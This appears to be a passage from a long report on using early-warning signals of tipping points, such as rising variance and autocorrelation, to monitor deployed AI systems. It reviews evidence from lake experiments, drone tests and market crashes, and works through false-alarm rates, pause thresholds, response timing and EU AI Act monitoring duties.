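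A deployer can avoid some of these problems by causing a small disturbance and timing the recovery. Suppose the forum switches off its assistant for a day, and the backlog rises by 50 and is still 20 above normal five days later. The recovery rate is ln(50/20)/5 = 0.18 a day, so the recovery time is 5.5 days. If the same test a few months later leaves the backlog 30 above normal after five days, the recovery time has grown to 9.8 days. Ordinary fluctuations affect each result, so the forum should repeat the test several times.

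Scheffer and colleagues note that ecologists can rarely disturb a natural system to measure how quickly it recovers. Many AI deployers could run this test on their own systems. The disturbance can be too small to risk tipping the system, and, based on models, disturbing a small part of a large system may be enough. A recovery test also distinguishes slower recovery from growing noise, both of which can raise the variance. In the simplest model, a system that recovers slowly (k = 0.9, noise variance 1) and one that recovers faster (k = 0.5, noise variance 4) both have a variance of about 5.3.

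### When the signals vanish, reverse or mislead

Variance can fall before a transition if the range of safe states is narrowing. Titus, Gelbaum and Watson (2019) worked out the mathematics of this effect in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*. We can picture the system as a ball in a well, shaken by noise. If the well becomes half as wide but stays just as deep, its sides are steeper, so the ball returns to the bottom four times as fast and the variance falls to a quarter. An autocorrelation of 0.9 would fall to 0.66. But the edge is now closer, and the average wait before the ball escapes also falls to a quarter.

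Titus and colleagues simulated 5,000 populations that were losing territory and could not survive below a minimum size. Variance and autocorrelation both fell by more than half, and every population collapsed. If a well narrows and flattens at the same time, the two effects can cancel, leaving no trend in either signal. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes therefore recommend testing for falls as well as rises, unless a model of the system predicts the direction.

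When k is negative, as in the navigation app's feedback loop, a reversal can occur as k approaches −1. At k = −0.95, the variance is 10.3 times the noise variance, the same as at 0.95, but the autocorrelation has fallen rather than risen.

Signals can also stay hidden because the deployer measures the wrong thing. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, studied measurements that mix a part of the system that is about to tip with a stable part. They used a *fold*, the standard type of tipping point, where the stable state and the point of no return meet and disappear. As the driver approaches a fold, the variance of the part about to tip rises in inverse proportion to the square root of the driver's remaining distance from the tipping point.

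Suppose the forum monitors its total number of posts, which includes unrelated chat whose variance is ten times that of the answers. If a deployer can detect a 50% rise in variance, they would detect the danger from the answers alone when the driver has covered 56% of the distance to the tipping point, but from the total only at 98%. A deployer who treats the total as a measure of answers will also overestimate the distance to the tipping point.

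Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen found other complications in systems with inertia. If damping is strong, the autocorrelation of the system's position may be close to 1 from the start, leaving little room for it to rise, while its velocity shows no slowing down. Noise that is correlated from one moment to the next makes variance rise faster near the tipping point, but also lengthens the windows needed to estimate the variance. They conclude that the absence of a signal is not evidence that a system is safe.

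Signals can also appear when no tipping point is near. A run of bad luck can push a system steadily away from its normal state until it collapses. Variance and autocorrelation will rise in a window of data that includes this drift, although the system was not slowing down. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) warns that analysts who study only systems that collapsed will therefore find "warnings" in some that never approached a tipping point. They need to run the same analysis on systems that survived. Changes in measurement can also mislead. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes give the example of a new sensor with a different level of error, and new logging software could have the same effect in an AI deployment.

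Even a genuine signal does not show whether the coming change is harmful. Recovery also slows before a system tips into a better state, and Scheffer and colleagues note that the signals tend to appear before some non-catastrophic changes.

### Forecasting when a system will tip

A strong trend does not prove that a tipping point is near. In *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, Masuda (2026) simulated a process with steadily growing noise but no tipping point. Its average tau was 0.87, higher than the 0.78 of a system that was about to tip.

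Masuda's alternative uses the shape of the rise. Near a tipping point, variance should follow the curve

V = a(u_c − u)^(−γ) + b

where u is the driver, u_c is its value at the tipping point, and a, b and γ are constants estimated from the data. The method takes 100 measurements at each value of the driver and fits both this curve and a straight line. If the curve fits much better three times in a row, after a penalty for its extra constants, the method raises an alarm and gives the estimated u_c as its forecast. In one run, it raised the alarm when the driver was at 2.70 and predicted a tipping point at 3.19. The true value was 3.08.

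The method detected 93 to 100% of approaching tipping points in seven simulated settings. It raised no false alarms in two systems without tipping points, each run 100 times. Its forecasts of where the tipping points lay were much less accurate. Depending on the setting, 21 to 91% of them were off by no more than a tenth of the driver's range. With correlated noise and unevenly spaced data, the method still detected 99% of tipping points, but only 32% of its forecasts were that accurate.

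The method has two limitations that matter for AI deployments. First, with up to 50 values of the driver, it can need 5,000 measurements, or nearly 14 years of daily data. Second, the noise in the process without a tipping point grew linearly, which is the alternative that the method tests. If variance accelerates for another reason, such as rapid user growth, the curve may fit well even though no tipping point is near. Masuda did not apply the method to real data.

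A deployer can also forecast a tipping point by extrapolating the recovery rate to zero. Near a fold, the square of the rate falls in a straight line if the driver moves steadily. Suppose the square is 0.04 in January, 0.03 in February and 0.02 in March, so the recovery time has grown from 5 days to 7.1. Extending the line to zero puts the tipping point in May. A deployer who doesn't know the type of tipping point can't tell whether that date is right, because at some other types the rate itself falls in a straight line, and the same three measurements would then put the tipping point in August.

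Du Plessis and colleagues list other reasons such forecasts can fail. The driver may speed up or reverse, a different part of the system may become the least stable, or the system may still be too far from the tipping point for the formula to apply. Neural networks trained on simulated tipping points sometimes give earlier warnings than these statistics, but they are still prone to false alarms on systems unlike their training data. Whatever the method, Du Plessis and colleagues recommend forecasting whether the forum will tip within a fixed period, such as three months, because nobody can disprove a prediction that it will tip some day.

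## How well early-warning signals have worked

Early-warning signals usually work in simulations that contain a tipping point. In real systems, they have worked best in experiments where researchers pushed the system towards instability. On ordinary monitoring data, they have done little better than chance.

### The whole-lake experiment

For *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), Carpenter, Cole and colleagues changed the food web of an entire lake. At first, the lake held mostly small, plankton-eating fish, along with 39 adult largemouth bass, which eat other fish. The researchers added 12 bass in July 2008 and 30 more in June and July 2009. The bass also bred, and the growing population ate the small fish or drove them into hiding near the shore. Larger plankton animals then became more common and grazed more heavily on the algae. For comparison, the team monitored a nearby lake with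 the same weather where bass already dominated.

Floating sensors measured chlorophyll, which indicates the amount of algae, every five minutes. Each day, the researchers calculated the usual signals from the previous 28 daily values. In July 2009, the autocorrelation in the altered lake was close to 1 and recovery from small disturbances had almost stopped. The variance was high for most of that summer, at times far above that of the comparison lake. The food web finished shifting around August 2010, more than a year after the warnings appeared.

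But the lake was already changing when the warnings appeared, so a manager would have seen them partway through the shift. Carpenter and colleagues also call their conditions ideal, because they added the bass slowly compared with how fast plankton respond, took frequent measurements, and knew what to expect based on a model of the lake and earlier experiments. They did not test whether anyone could still have stopped the shift, although researchers in a later experiment halted an algal bloom after a warning.

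### Lakes under ordinary monitoring

Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems*, studied five lakes that experts believed had passed a tipping point. They had 16 records leading up to a sudden shift, for example in algae or water clarity. For each, they calculated the trends in autocorrelation, standard deviation, skewness and the density ratio, which compares slow fluctuations with fast ones. At least one of the four moved in the predicted direction in 14 of the 16 records, sometimes more than ten years ahead. That sounds impressive, but tossing a coin for each indicator would have produced similar results:

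| Result | Lakes | Coin tosses, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Trends in the predicted direction, out of 64 | 36 | 32 |
| Records with at least one correct trend, out of 16 | 14 | 15 |
| Records where autocorrelation and standard deviation both rose | 5 | 4 |
| Records with all four trends correct | 1 | 1 |
| Records with all four trends wrong | 2 | 1 |

This comparison is rough because the indicators are not independent. In a stricter test against surrogate data, only three of the 64 trends were significant for more than half of the window sizes, about as many as chance would produce. The long lead times were not very useful either. In 17 cases, the trend was already in the predicted direction when Gsell and colleagues used only the first three years of the record, so it gave little indication of when the shift would come.

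Gsell and colleagues could not measure how often the indicators give false alarms in real lakes because they had no records from similar lakes that stayed stable. O'Brien and colleagues found classic tipping points in only 4 of 18 plankton records. They compared 44 series that led up to such a point with 242 that did not. They prepared the data in whatever way gave the best results for the lakes that tipped, so their figures are a best case.

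The best method combined several time series from the same lake and gave a warning when an indicator crossed a threshold. It classified 59% of cases correctly with monthly data and 71% with yearly data, but the uncertainty was wide (38 to 77% and 47 to 87%), so neither result is clearly better than guessing. The standard moving-window procedure, applied to one series at a time, classified only 29% of the yearly series correctly.

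A neural network trained to recognise tipping points was correct about 41% of the time. One version caught 88% of the approaching transitions in yearly data, but it also raised an alarm for 94% of the series with no transition, so an alarm was very slight evidence against a transition. When O'Brien and colleagues rescaled the data, the network instead missed 92% of the transitions.

These results count against the signals, but they test the theory only weakly because the measurements were so infrequent. Algae reproduce within days. If their recovery time doubled from 5 days to 10, the autocorrelation of monthly data would rise only from 0.00 to 0.05, too little to detect reliably even with 17 years of measurements. Gsell and colleagues found no link between how often a lake was measured and how often the indicators failed, but they could only compare fortnightly with monthly data, and both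 may be too infrequent.

### Drones with damaged propellers

A drone is more like many AI deployments than a lake is, because software constantly corrects its behaviour and can hide a growing fault. In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) cut the tips off a self-flying drone's propeller blades and measured the autocorrelation of its rotor speeds. The drone still flew almost normally at 10% damage, occasionally shot upwards out of control at 15% in demanding flight, and consistently did so at about 30%.

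The researchers flew drones 247 times at 0, 10 and 15% damage, either hovering or following a course, with and without wind. The probability that autocorrelation was higher in a damaged drone than in an undamaged one was 0.59 at 10% damage (95% interval 0.54 to 0.63) and 0.76 at 15% (0.72 to 0.80). A probability of 0.5 would mean that damage made no difference.

The signal is therefore real, but a single reading does not detect damage reliably. Suppose the readings follow bell curves of equal width, and the operator sets the threshold so that 20% of readings from undamaged drones exceed it. The alarm would then detect about 30% of cases with 10% damage and 56% of cases with 15% damage. Combining readings from many flights would be more reliable.

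Autocorrelation also responded to weaknesses that the researchers had not introduced. Damage to a rear propeller raised it more than damage to a front one, probably because the battery sits at the back and the rear rotors carry more load. A second drone, whose software relies less on the sensors that damage disturbs, could hover at 55% damage, and its autocorrelation also rose with damage.

The method needs readings from a healthy system for comparison, so it may give no useful warning if the system was close to instability from the start. It also doesn't show what is causing a problem or how near the threshold is. In theory, autocorrelation approaches 1 at the tipping point, but a system can fail while it is still well below 1. In a variation on the cart simulation, van Beers and colleagues made the cart lighter and so harder to control. The median autocorrelation was 0.71 at 2 kg and 0.79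 at 0.2 kg, where the pole fell in one run out of 100. At 0.1 kg, the pole fell in every run.

A follow-up from July 2026, *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (van Beers, Solanki and colleagues, 2026), tried to predict the moment of failure. It used data from four drones that lost control 91 times, mostly because the pilot had deliberately put them into a rapid spin. The software measures autocorrelation over three windows, such as the last 0.6, 1 and 1.5 seconds, and compares it with the values in normal flight and those expected near a loss of control. As instability builds, the shortest window usually triggers first. The longest should follow 0.9 seconds later, when the drone is about to tip past 90 degrees. If the middle window triggers sooner than expected, the software predicts an earlier loss of control.

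On one drone, the software detected all 34 losses of control before they happened and correctly cleared 9 of 11 normal flights. It did almost as well without any data from losses of control, using only the theoretical expectation that autocorrelation would be between 0.9 and 1. It also detected every uncontrolled climb by two other drones, and cleared 12 of 13 normal flights by one of them. The method is not meant for sudden failures such as collisions.

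### The bias from studying collapses

Many studies of early-warning signals begin with a known collapse and look for signals in the data before it. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings compare this to a mistake in a criminal trial. A mathematician testified that a random person had less than a one in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description, and the lower courts convicted a man who matched. The Supreme Court of California reversed the decision in 1968. Even at those odds, an innocent person may well match among millions of people, so a match alone does not prove guilt.

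A stable system is unlikely to collapse by chance, but someone who searches the historical record for collapses will find the cases where it happened. Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations under constant conditions and selected 266 that died out by chance. Before collapsing, many of these populations had much stronger upward trends in variance and autocorrelation than populations that survived under the same conditions.

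The later collapse of these populations doesn't show that the warnings were right. At the time of the warning, a collapse was still unlikely because the population was being pulled back towards its normal size, and most populations that strayed as far would have recovered. Cutting the final decline out of the data would reduce the bias, but analysts rarely know where that decline began and might remove a genuine signal as well.

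Boettiger and Hastings did better with a more specific test. They fitted a model of a system approaching a fold and found no evidence of an approach in any of the 266 cases. They warn that this method may also be subject to the bias. The only complete solution is to repeat an experiment and count every run, whatever the outcome, as the drone researchers did when they compared damage levels.

Managers also have to interpret the signals without knowing whether a collapse will follow. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* found no warning signals in either species. That could mean the birds are safe or that the signals don't work for them. The paper adds that managers still need criteria for how large a change in a signal indicates an imminent collapse.

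Error rates can at least be estimated for a particular set of data. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), also by Boettiger and Hastings, fits two models to the same record, one stable and one approaching a tipping point, and simulates 500 new records from each. If a signal has similar values in both sets, it can't distinguish a stable system from one approaching a tipping point with that amount of data. Common indicators had quite high error rates even under favourable assumptions.

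### Why most alarms would be false

Even a fairly good signal gives mostly false alarms when collapses are rare. Suppose that 2% of deployments collapse in a year, and that a signal detects 70% of those but also raises an alarm for 20% of the others. For 1,000 deployments, the results would be:

| | Will collapse | Will not collapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 14 | 196 | 210 |
| No alarm | 6 | 784 | 790 |

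Only 14 of the 210 alarms, or 6.7%, are correct. An alarm still raises the estimated chance of collapse from 2% to 6.7%, and the absence of one lowers it to 0.8%. A 6.7% chance may justify a closer look, but it would rarely justify withdrawing a useful system.

These assumptions are more favourable than the results of the lake studies. The best all-round indicator that O'Brien and colleagues tested on yearly data detected 70% of transitions and gave false alarms in 48% of other cases. If 2% of systems were about to collapse, only 2.9% of its alarms would be correct. The drone forecaster is much more accurate, but losses of control may also be much rarer. If one flight in 1,000 lost control, and the forecaster caught every loss but gave false alarms on 8% of normal flights, about 1.2% of its alarms would be correct. That might be acceptable if each alarm only made the drone fly more gently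 for a second.

The false alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to 1.4% for half of the alarms in the table to be correct. It may be easier to use the signal only where a collapse is plausible. Perhaps 20% of deployments with a known feedback loop that has already come close to instability would collapse in a year, and 47% of the alarms in that group would then be correct.

A second signal would also help if its errors were independent of the first signal's. With the same error rates, two alarms together would raise the estimated chance of collapse from 2% to 20%. But autocorrelation and variance calculated from the same data are often wrong at the same time, for instance during a run of bad luck, so their agreement is much weaker evidence.

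### What the method needs, and whether AI deployments have it

The lake experiment and the drone tests met five conditions that ordinary monitoring often does not:

| Condition | Whole-lake experiment | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| Slow approach | Researchers added bass over two summers, while plankton respond within days | Damage increased in steps and stayed constant during each flight |
| Suitable tipping point | Earlier experiments had shown that bass can transform the food web | Delays and vibration were known to make the controller unstable |
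| Fast sampling | Every five minutes | Hundreds of times a second in the follow-up |
| Stable background | A second lake showed the effects of weather | Undamaged flights showed normal behaviour |
| Right variable | Chlorophyll, which responds strongly to changes in the food web | Rotor speeds, which reflect the controller's corrections |

Many AI deployments fail the first condition because their developers keep changing them. Suppose a developer updates a service every eight weeks. To see whether the recovery rate has changed, an analyst needs at least two windows of data, each about 200 times as long as the service takes to recover from a disturbance. Both windows fit between updates only if recovery takes less than three and a half hours. An automated pricing system might recover that fast, but people's habits and skills take longer.

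*Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions* (Clements and Ozgul, 2016) states that, in non-biological systems, the strength of early-warning signals depends partly on how fast the transition happens. A company that doubles its users every month may therefore get a weaker warning than one that grows slowly, as well as having less time to collect data.

The second condition is that the harm involves a tipping point preceded by slowing down. Most of the harms described so far did not need a tipping point. The GPT-4o update changed the chatbot in a single step, and the navigation services in Rome became harmful gradually as more drivers used them. Tipping points are more plausible where models retrain on their own effects or where many automated systems react to one another, but a deployer should have evidence of such a feedback loop before looking for warnings.

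AI deployments can be sampled much more often. A platform can record every click, and a trading system can record every order. Tests of the signals on past market crashes have nevertheless given mixed results. The data that arrive fastest also usually measure use rather than benefit. A school may know within seconds that a pupil has asked an AI tutor for an answer, but not know until an exam months later whether the pupil has learned anything. Frequent measurements of use can therefore show that use is becoming unstable without showing a decline in learning.

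A stable background is rare. If the number of users doubles and each behaves independently, exactly as before, the variance of their total activity doubles, which looks like a warning, while the variance of their average activity halves, which could hide one. Marketing campaigns, school holidays and competitors' products also cause trends. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show early-warning signals although they have no critical transition.

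A hold-out group of people without the AI system could serve the same purpose as the second lake. If variance rises equally in both groups, the system probably isn't the cause. This works less well when the groups influence each other, because instability in one can spread to the other, and a real warning can then be mistaken for the effect of something outside the system.

Choosing the right variable may be the hardest condition to meet. For example, a forum that tracks only its total number of posts could miss the danger. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, showed that the usual signals can be absent before a collapse even in fairly simple ecological models. They add that people often understand a system well enough to choose the right variable only after it has collapsed.

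The drone studies suggest looking at the corrections that keep a system stable. In an AI deployment, this might mean tracking the changes to a model at each retraining, or how often staff override its decisions. But this would measure the system's stability, not the harm it causes.

A developer can test the method on its own system by copying the design of the drone experiments. For example, the developer could run a recommender with simulated users and strengthen the feedback loop in steps until the recommendations become unstable. If autocorrelation rises beforehand in most runs, but rarely rises in runs where the loop stays the same, the signal may be worth monitoring in the live system. If the signal fails in the simulation, where the developer controls background conditions and can measure everything, it is very unlikely to work with real users.

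## Setting alarms and responding to them

An alarm that is usually false can still be worth acting on. If a false alarm leads a hospital to pause a triage tool for a day, patients lose a day's benefit, but if the hospital ignores a true alarm, some of them may die. Whether to respond depends on how much harm each mistake would do, and a response helps only if it comes before most of the harm.

### How likely harm must be to justify a pause

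Let p be the probability that a system has become harmful or is about to. Let F be the cost of a needless pause, and L the loss that a justified pause avoids, after subtracting the cost of the pause itself. A deployer who pauses expects to lose (1 − p)F, because the pause is a mistake only if there was no harm to prevent. A deployer who carries on expects to lose pL. Pausing is therefore the better choice when pL is greater than (1 − p)F, which means

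p > F/(F + L)

The threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%, if L is 20 times F, and 1/6, or 16.7%, if L is five times F. The hypothetical system with 14 correct alarms and 196 false ones is right 6.7% of the time, so its alarms justify a pause in the first case but not in the second. Pausing for all 210 alarms loses 196F on the false ones and saves 14L on the correct ones. The saving is 280F in the first case, for a net gain of 84F, and 70F in the second, for a net loss of 126F.

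Deployers rarely know F and L exactly, but they need only the ratio between them. When harm is 6.7% likely, a pause is worthwhile if L is more than 14 times F. The ratio is easy to get wrong when the losses fall on different people. A company bears most of F, as lost revenue, while its users bear most of L. If L is 20F but the company counts only the tenth it would have to pay for, it will wait until harm is 33% likely.

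If a pause costs the same whether or not it was needed, F + L is the whole harm that the pause prevents, and the threshold is the cost of the pause divided by that harm. If half the harm has already happened when the alarm sounds, the threshold doubles from 4.8% to 9.5%. Dependence on the system also raises the threshold. If a clinic no longer employs the people who used to do the work, a pause may cost four times as much as in the first year, which raises the threshold from 4.8% to 19%. Maintaining a manual procedure costs money, but it reduces the cost of a pause.

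### Responses short of a full stop

A deployer can often take a cheaper step first. Suppose a bank has an AI adviser for customers in debt. The table gives invented costs in thousands of pounds. Each response includes the ones above it.

| Response | Cost if needless | Loss avoided if harm is real | Worth taking when harm is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check more conversations | 1 | 49 | 2% |
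| Stop adding new customers | 5 | 85 | 10% |
| Withdraw the adviser from customers most at risk | 20 | 130 | 25% |
| Withdraw it from everyone | 60 | 170 | 50% |

Each threshold comes from applying the formula to the *extra* cost and the *extra* loss avoided, compared with the row above. Moving from partial to full withdrawal costs 40 more and avoids 40 more, so the threshold is 50%. If the only alternative were to do nothing, the threshold for full withdrawal would be 26%. A deployer with no intermediate steps must therefore either stop too readily or leave people exposed.

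At a 6.7% probability of harm, the bank should only check more conversations. If those checks also raise an alarm, the probability rises to 20%, as in the earlier example of two independent signals, and the bank should stop adding customers.

### The time budget

Working through these steps takes time. Detection, decision and rollback together must take less time than serious harm needs to build up.

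Suppose an update makes the bank's adviser recommend repayments that customers can't afford, and after 12 days some of them start missing their rent. Staff grade a sample of the advice every day, and the update lowers the average grade by one standard deviation. A CUSUM chart with a threshold of 5 takes about ten days to detect the drop. A committee that meets weekly then has to approve any rollback, which adds three and a half days on average.

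| Arrangement | Detection | Decision | Rollback | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly committee | 10 | 3.5 | 1 | 14.5 |
| Duty manager decides the same day | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 11.5 |
| Committee, with four times as many graded conversations | 4 | 3.5 | 1 | 8.5 |
| Duty manager and more grading | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 5.5 |

The committee alone would act too late. A duty manager would barely meet the deadline on average, but detection often takes longer than average, so the bank also needs more grading. Rollback is often the shortest stage, and in the GPT-4o episode it took about one of roughly five days.

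In faster systems, a person may not have time to decide. Suppose an AI agent that buys advertising space starts overpaying by £2,000 a second. If the company can afford to lose £60,000, it has 30 seconds to stop the agent. A monitor takes a reading every second, the fault shifts the readings by two standard deviations, and stopping the agent takes two seconds. A one-sided CUSUM chart with a threshold of 5 detects the fault in about four seconds, so stopping the agent automatically would limit the loss to about £12,000. If an employee needs five minutes to read the alert and decide, the loss would be about £612,000.

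Automatic stops need a higher threshold because the monitor takes a reading every second. By Siegmund's approximation, this chart would give a false alarm about every 16 minutes. Raising the threshold to 15 would reduce that to about one every eight months and increase detection time only to 11 seconds, so the whole response would still take less than half the time allowed. Successive readings are probably correlated, though, so the company should test the chart on its own data first. Stock exchanges also decide in advance when to stop, using circuit breakers that halt trading automatically after a large fall in prices.

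### A lake where the response worked

*Reversal Of A Cyanobacterial Bloom In Response To Early Warnings* (2017) describes an experiment, led by the environmental scientist Michael Pace, that tested the whole sequence from warning to response in a Michigan lake. The team gradually added nutrients to the lake, as run-off from farms or a city would, to cause a bloom of cyanobacteria (blue-green algae). They enriched a second lake continuously and left a third alone. They stopped adding nutrients to the first lake when indicators of its resilience, such as variance and autocorrelation, exceeded limits set beforehand.

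Algal growth in that lake soon declined, and conditions became similar to those in the lake without added nutrients. The lake that kept receiving nutrients had a large bloom. The warnings came more than two weeks before the bloom, according to *Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms*, an article in UVA Today, the University of Virginia's news service.

However, managers can't count on two weeks' warning. *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* (Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) summarises six enrichment experiments by the same group, five of which produced blooms. At least one indicator gave a warning in all but one instance, but the warnings came from 1 to 61 days ahead. A one-day warning would be too late for a manager who needs a week to cut off the nutrients.

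The circumstances of Pace's experiment made a response unusually easy. The researchers were adding the nutrients themselves, so they could stop at once. They had already agreed on the limits, so they did not have to debate whether the readings were alarming. The lake could still recover without help, and the other two lakes showed roughly what would have happened with and without the nutrients. But the team stopped the nutrients in only one lake, so the experiment shows that such a response can work, not how often it will. Pace told UVA Today that it would be better to reduce nutrients from the start than to rely on warnings.

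A platform that retrains its recommender on users' clicks can respond effectively to an alarm if it can pause the retraining within hours and has a hold-out group to show what is normal. So can a company whose pricing software reacts mainly to its own earlier prices. A hospital that rents a model from a supplier has less control, because it can stop using the model but can't repair it. If the instability comes from many companies' systems reacting to one another, a single deployer can't control all the systems causing it.

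Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cannot roll them back. A workshop participant quoted in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) called such models "impossible to retract".

### When a rollback is not enough

Lakes also show how hysteresis can make a rollback fail. Once a lake has turned cloudy, nutrients may have to fall far below the level that tipped it before the water clears. Reducing nutrients therefore often fails, as *Combatting cyanobacteria with hydrogen peroxide* explains, and managers need further measures, such as changing the food web.

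Suppose volunteers left the forum from the earlier example when its AI assistant was answering 70% of the questions, and they will come back only if that share falls below 30%. Cutting the share to 60% would not bring them back. Switching the assistant off would leave newcomers with nobody to answer their questions. The company would have to invite volunteers back, perhaps pay some of them for a few months, and reduce the assistant's share as they return.

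A fault may also come back if a developer restores an old model but then retrains it on data that the faulty version influenced. The developer therefore needs to keep the earlier data as well as the earlier model, and to mark which records date from the faulty period.

A trial withdrawal from one office can double as a rehearsal. It shows how long a rollback takes and how much a pause costs, the figures needed for the time budget and the cost threshold. It also shows whether the staff can still do the work without the AI.

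### Who acts on an alarm

Many organisations seem to have no settled plan for responding to alarms. For a report published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and gathered the views of more than 200 people at three workshops in spring 2025. Participants said it was unclear what to do after detecting an anomaly, and one asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" They wanted baselines for normal performance and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review, but had not agreed how often to check. The workshops collected opinions, so they do not show how many organisations lack a plan.

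Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The last comes closest to covering whether people are better off with a system. Their report lists the lack of measures for such benefits as a gap and describes research on feedback loops between people and AI as insufficient.

A deployer can set out in a written rule who may take each step and who replaces that person at night or on holiday. The employee who receives the alarm should be able to order more checks or halt a roll-out without approval. Full withdrawal may need a senior manager, preferably one whose pay does not depend on how much people use the system. Participants in the workshops described competitive pressure and a habit of moving fast even in high-stakes fields, so a manager who has to make a new case for each pause will often lose.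 The rule should also state what evidence would justify a restart, because the pressure to resume grows while the system is off.

### Why people stop responding to alarms

An alarm system can be useful and still seem broken to the people who respond to it. If each alarm has a 6.7% chance of being correct, there is a 50% chance that the first ten are all false. Employees who have investigated ten false alarms may reasonably start to ignore new ones, even though acting on every alarm would be worthwhile if L is 20 times F.

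It helps to tell employees in advance how many false alarms to expect, and to make the first response require little effort. The deployer should also record what each investigation finds. If each alarm has the same 6.7% chance of being real, 45 false alarms in a row would happen only about 4% of the time, so such a run would be a good reason to recalibrate the monitor. Without a record, employees are more likely to quietly mute the monitor instead.

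A successful response can also look like a false alarm. If a deployer pauses a system and nothing bad happens, the pause may have prevented the harm or may have been unnecessary. In Pace's experiment, the bloom in the continuously enriched lake suggested that the response had prevented one in the other lake. A deployer can seldom leave people exposed to a suspected harm for comparison, but it may be able to test the paused version in a simulation or on past cases.

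Requests for feedback go unanswered for similar reasons. One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore automatic pop-up surveys, or answer them only when unhappy. A rise in complaints may therefore reflect a change in who responds rather than in the system.

### Legal duties in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act sets monitoring duties for *high-risk* systems. These include AI for certain listed uses, such as managing critical infrastructure, and AI safety components in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 26*, part of an online guide to the Act, lists deployers' duties. They must monitor the system in line with its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority". If they have reason to think using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety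 or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the authorities and the provider (the company that supplies it).

The Act does not state how probable the danger must be, so a deployer whose own calculation gives a threshold of 16.7% could be legally required to stop sooner. Deployers must also keep the logs they control for at least six months. That is too short for some slow changes, such as the reversal that Facebook measured after two years, so a deployer may want to keep logs longer where data protection law allows it.

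Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant. They must also report serious incidents. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) quotes the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment.

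The European Commission's *Article 73* normally gives a provider up to 15 days to report an incident after the provider or deployer learns of it, but only 10 days for a death and 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A deployer that can't reach the provider must report the incident itself. The law firm Freshfields says this includes cases where the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours. The provider must then investigate and correct the problem, but it must tell the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause. Saving a copy of the system and its logs before a rollback is a sensible precaution.

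Most of these duties are not yet in force for deployers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), or the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026.

| Date | What applies or falls due |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus entered into force |
| 2 September 2027 | Commission guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | Deployers' duties for the listed uses |
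| 2 August 2028 | Deployers' duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older systems intended for public authorities |

It is less clear what providers have to do before the dates in the table. The Omnibus did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, and Digital Policy Alert, a website that tracks legislation, lists both as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in some regulated products. But the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until the dates in the table.

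Other systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, for example through a major update. Growing use or a feedback loop would not end the exemption, however much harm it caused.

The Omnibus also helps deployers look for harm to particular groups. Under strict conditions, it allows but does not require them to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to detect bias that is likely to harm people, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs.

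Incident reports are better suited to sudden, visible failures than to a gradual loss of benefit. If a system raises the rate of some bad outcome from 5% to 5.5%, nobody may be able to trace any single case to it. Rao and colleagues cite the same concern, that harm spread across thousands of people may be invisible in any one of them. A comparison with people who do not have the system could reveal such harm, but Article 72 requires providers only to gather enough data to check that the system still complies with the Act.

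## Trading algorithms

Automated trading normally benefits investors through faster trades and some lower costs, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). But the same speed can turn a manageable error into a disaster within minutes. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, programs that were mostly working as designed reacted to one another and drove prices down. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to the market. The programs at the centre of both events followed fixed rules, so they were simpler than trading systems that learn from data.

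### The flash crash

The official account comes from a joint report by the SEC and the US futures regulator, which *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length. The account centres on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. All times are New York time.

1. At 2:32 pm, when markets were already volatile and buyers scarce, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against a fall. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price and however little time the sale took.
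2. High-frequency traders and other short-term traders bought many of the contracts at first. Arbitrageurs also bought futures while selling the matching shares and funds, which passed the pressure on to the stock market.
3. By 2:45:28, fewer than 1,050 contracts of buy orders were left, under 1% of the number at the start of the day. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, and at that pace it could have used up the remaining buy orders in 23 seconds.
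4. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to recover.
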